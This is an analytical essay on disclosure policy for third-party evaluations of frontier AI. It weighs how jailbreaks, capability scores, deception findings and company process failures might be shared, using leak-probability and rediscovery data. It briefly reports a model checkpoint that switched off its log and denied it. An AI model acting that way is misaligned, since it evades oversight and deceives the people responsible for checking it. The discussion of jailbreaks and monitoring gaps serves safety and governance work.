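Outsiders have published many critical findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluators between March 2023 and August 2026, and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they might point to a credible safety hazard. Academics can test a public model without the developer's permission, so these totals do not measure how freely partner testers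 can publish.

Publication often had no visible effect. Of 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a change, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. The 154 would therefore include any flaws that companies fixed quietly, as well as those they ignored. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

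### Why published cases cannot give a rate

To work out what share of serious findings developers bury, outsiders need to know the total number that testers made. If the public knows of 20 serious findings from tests before release, the published reports would look the same whether testers made only those 20 and developers buried none, or testers made 100 and developers buried 80%.

Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A developer is more willing to publish a warning if it has already fixed the problem, as Anthropic said it had with Claude Opus 4. Counting testers' complaints does not correct for this, because approval clauses can silence testers, and those who want more work have reason not to complain. Labenz waited a year to speak publicly, and might never have done so if OpenAI's board had not dismissed Altman.

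Scientists call a similar problem the file-drawer effect, in which researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Medical researchers often guard against it by registering a drug trial before it begins, so that others can see if the results never appear. A developer and a tester could do the same by giving an independent body the model's code name, the purpose of the test and the start date. The body could keep the entry secret until the model's release, or until a fixed date if the developer never released it. Anyone could then count the tests that had produced no public result and ask why. A register would still miss anything that a tester noticed but never wrote down.

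## Weighing leaks against burial for different kinds of finding

Outsiders cannot measure how often developers bury findings, and too few leaks are known to estimate how often findings leak. Outsiders can still work out what would happen to a given finding under each of the six arrangements.

### One jailbreak under six arrangements

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak 12 days before a model's planned launch. The jailbreak is a short text that makes the model help with hacking, and it works for anyone who pastes it in. The tester tells the developer the same day. The developer considers the problem minor, launches on schedule without a fix, and tells nobody unless a contract or law requires it to.

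| Arrangement | Who knows on day 0 | Who else knows at launch (day 12) | Who else knows on day 45 | Who else knows on day 90 | Who can delay release | Who can publish if the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides (OpenAI's supplier terms) | Tester and developer | No one | No one | No one | Developer | No one |
| Deadline (a clause in the tester's contract) | Tester and developer | No one | The public, if the deadline is 45 days | The public, if the deadline is 45 or 90 days | Developer | Tester, after the deadline |
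| Closed circle (Frontier Model Forum) | Tester and developer | Other members, if the developer tells them | Same | Same | Developer | No one |
| Government first (a test by CAISI) | CAISI and developer | Any agencies CAISI tells | Same | Same | Developer, perhaps under official pressure | Possibly CAISI, whose agreements are secret |
| Reporting by law (EU Code of Practice) | Tester and developer | The AI Office, if the full report is ready | The AI Office | The AI Office | Developer; the Commission can restrict the model after launch | EU authorities, as a warning |
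| Freedom to publish (METR's terms at Anthropic) | Tester and developer | The public, but not the wording | Same | Same | Developer | Tester, at launch |

Whichever arrangement applies, only the developer can simply postpone the launch, so telling others early helps mainly if they can persuade the developer to wait or can protect themselves.

Customers start using the model on day 12. They go uninformed for 33 days under a 45-day deadline and for 78 days under a 90-day deadline. Under the EU's code, the AI Office may not get the full report until about day 33 if the developer sends an interim one first. Customers would find out soonest under METR's terms, but even then they might not hear about the jailbreak, because Anthropic can redact certain sensitive findings and might count the jailbreak as one.

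The same wording may work on other developers' models, but none of the six arrangements guarantees that those developers receive it. The Forum's exchange is the best way to share it, though this developer would have to choose to use it.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Each extra recipient is another possible source of a leak. If each of n recipients leaks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

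The values of p below are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured how often recipients of AI findings leak them. We use five recipients because a Frontier Model Forum company could tell five other members. Fifty is about the size of the first Glasswing group, and Anthropic later added about 150 partners.

| Recipients | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
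| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 150 | 13.9% | 77.9% | More than 99.9% |

Each recipient is a whole organisation, so p has to cover every employee who sees the finding and every computer that stores it. p also grows with time, because a company that would probably keep a secret for a week may not keep it for three months.

Independence is doubtful because one event can expose many recipients at once. If all 50 kept the jailbreak on the same server and it could leak only through a break-in there, the chance of a leak would be the chance of that break-in. For a given average p, such clustering makes a leak less likely than the formula predicts. But p may rise as the group grows, since members of a large group may feel less responsible and expect a leak to be harder to trace.

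Recipients also differ in how careful they are, so vetting them well can matter more than keeping the list short. Suppose 49 organisations each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance. The risk of at least one leak is about 24%, but it falls to about 5% if the developer leaves out the careless one.

### Whether someone else would find the flaw anyway

Secrecy also fails if an attacker finds the same flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often more than one person finds the same software flaw.

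In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records from a private group that wrote exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. They checked how many of the flaws in those records other people later found and made public.

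| | Herr and colleagues | Ablon and Bogart |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | 207 exploits from one private group |
| Years | 2009 to 2017 | 2002 to 2016 |
| Found again within 90 days | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android | 0.87% |
| Found again within a year | 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android | 5.76% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of flaw studied. The private group looked for flaws that governments could use in operations, which may be harder to find than the flaws people report to Google for a reward. The searchers also differed. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that both Google's automated testing and an outsider had found, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit writers may use different techniques from people who publish what they find.

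The studies also stopped counting at different points. Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports only until the maker released a fix, because after that people had little reason to report the flaw. Ablon and Bogart calculated what share of its flaws an organisation would lose in each period if it regularly discarded those that had become public. When they counted all 14 years together, the overlap reached about 40%.

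Neither study could count flaws that attackers found and kept secret. Hanno Böck, a technology journalist, objected that nobody could know the true rediscovery rate for the private exploits without seeing the secret flaws that everyone else held. That is a good reason to treat the 5.76% as a minimum. The higher figures may be too high, because researchers follow one another's work and some of the duplicates in Herr and colleagues' data may not have been independent.

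### What AI has changed

Ablon and Bogart pointed out that even a well-hidden flaw could be found repeatedly if many researchers used the same techniques. AI tools have made that much more common, and they also encourage people to look for the same kinds of flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying they concentrated on memory corruption, a common type of programming error, because such flaws are relatively easy to confirm.

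Linux kernel developers have seen the result. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who wrote that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said that cases of two people finding the same bug, which had never happened before, now came up daily. In the mailing-list discussion that Bachmeyer joined, Greg Kroah-Hartman said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools.

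These accounts come from one project and don't give a rate, but two experiments do. Their results seem to depend heavily on how difficult the flaws are. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tried ten small, cheap models on 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with AI. The best model found 65 of them in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. But the researchers worked for AISLE, and they told each model which files to examine, so it didn't have to search a whole project.

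*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model and gave three other models three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. The flaws were evidently not easy for every model to find. But GPT-5.5 found three of the six for about $61 in all, which a criminal could easily afford.

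Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared claims about AI with a decade of public records. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix had not noticeably changed. Reported flaws therefore stay secret for about as long as before, while many more people have tools that could find them. The time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed either, so faster rediscovery has not yet visibly sped up attacks.

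None of this evidence covers jailbreaks. A jailbreak in an unreleased model differs from a software flaw because only the developer's staff and invited testers can try prompts on the model until day 12, so an outsider is very unlikely to find it. After launch, anyone with an account can look for it. A jailbreak that one team can find within hours, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, probably won't stay secret for 90 days.

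The more likely attackers are to find a jailbreak themselves, the less a leak adds to the danger. Suppose the developer tells 50 organisations about a jailbreak and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding it themselves, telling the organisations raises the chance that attackers get it from 10% to about 46%. If they have a 90% chance of finding it, the increase is only from 90% to about 94%. An easily found jailbreak therefore justifies warning more people early, provided they can do something about it.

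Developers could estimate the rate of rediscovery by counting how often two people report the same jailbreak. They would also need to know whether a finder has told anyone else. Longpre and colleagues found that the organisations that receive reports consider public disclosure critical in deciding what to fix first. But only the forms of CERT and Google's reward programme, among those the researchers compared, asked about it.

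### Publishing the conclusion without the method

People who call for secrecy and people who call for publication are often talking about different parts of a finding. Customers and officials need the conclusion to act, for instance that a model has an unfixed jailbreak that unlocks help with hacking. To repeat the result, someone would need the method, in this case the exact wording of the jailbreak.

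The Linux kernel's rules already treat a flaw differently from the steps that trigger it. An older version of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* told people to report flaws privately unless they were already public or trivial to discover, such as with a widely available scanner. A newer version tells them to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. But it also tells them not to publish those steps, called a reproducer, and to say only that they have one.

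A testing contract could do the same by letting the tester publish the conclusion at launch and the wording only after a fix, or never. Customers would then learn on day 12 that they shouldn't connect the model to sensitive systems and that the developer had known about the problem since day 0.

A conclusion can still help attackers if it is too precise. In the AISLE experiment, cheap models found most of the flaws once they were told which files to read, so naming the faulty file in a notice would have saved attackers much of the search. Some jailbreaks, such as the one Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5, are so simple that a description is enough to let others use them. A public notice should therefore state the kind of harm without revealing the kind of attack that caused it.

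### Capability scores

If a model's score on a hacking or biology test leaked, most of the damage would be commercial, so a developer can safely tell more people about it than about a jailbreak. Banks and power companies have good reason to want the hacking score before launch, since they could use it to judge how urgently to patch their systems.

Testers can usually publish a score without the dangerous parts of the method, such as the test questions or a classified step in making a weapon. But readers need to know how the testers calculated it, as METR's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

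Keeping a score secret after launch achieves little, because other people can run their own tests on the public model. If the developer uses the model only internally, nobody else can measure it, so a score the developer buries may never become public.

### Evidence of deception

The developer never released the model checkpoint that switched off its log and denied it, so nobody outside could find the behaviour again. Secrecy works well for a jailbreak that outsiders are unlikely to rediscover, because attackers probably won't find it either. But it is more dangerous to keep deception secret when outsiders are unlikely to rediscover it, because nobody else can give the warning.

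A leak would do the public little harm, so there is a strong case for publishing at launch, or on a fixed date if the developer never releases the model.

A tester could publish the conclusion without the method here too, but readers would have less reason to believe it. A few lines of a model's reasoning can be the main evidence of whether it deceived its user or made a mistake, and people who cannot read those lines have to trust the tester. It would usually be better to publish the transcript and withhold only the exact test, so that developers cannot train on it. Other evaluators could receive the test in confidence and check the result.

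### Failures of the developer's own procedures

Some findings are about the company itself. A tester might learn that staff skipped a test the company's safety policy required, or that they never passed a warning to the board, as Labenz believed had happened with GPT-4. Few outsiders could discover such a failure on their own, and the staff who review the tester's draft may be the people it criticises. An approval clause is therefore more harmful here than for any other kind of finding.

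A tester can easily report that a company released a model before finishing its required tests, while leaving out employees' names, their messages and how the model works. Security gaps, such as those METR found in Anthropic's monitoring systems, are the main exception because thieves could use the details. The tester could report at once that gaps existed and whether the company had closed them, and publish the rest later or not at all.

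The board should usually hear first because it can order the staff to fix the problem. It should not be able to keep the finding secret indefinitely, since directors may also prefer to avoid embarrassment.

### Disagreements about facts and about trust

Some of the disagreements between the six views are about facts. Supporters of closed circles assume that members rarely leak, while supporters of deadlines assume that other people will soon find the same flaw. Developers' own records of broken NDAs and duplicate jailbreak reports could test both assumptions. Two other factual questions are whether a deadline makes developers fix models faster, where the existing evidence comes from software, and whether developers stop inviting evaluators who criticise them.

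People would still disagree about who should decide which details are too dangerous to publish, even if they all accepted that each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the jailbreak and that attackers had a 20% chance of finding it within 90 days. OpenAI can argue that it knows its model best, and a critic can reply that it also has the most to lose from publication. An evaluator has less to lose, but it may depend on the developer for access or have friends who work there.

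Supporters of confidential government testing and supporters of reporting laws agree that officials should hear about serious dangers. They disagree about whether to trust an intelligence agency that may want to use a flaw itself or a regulator with less expertise in hacking.
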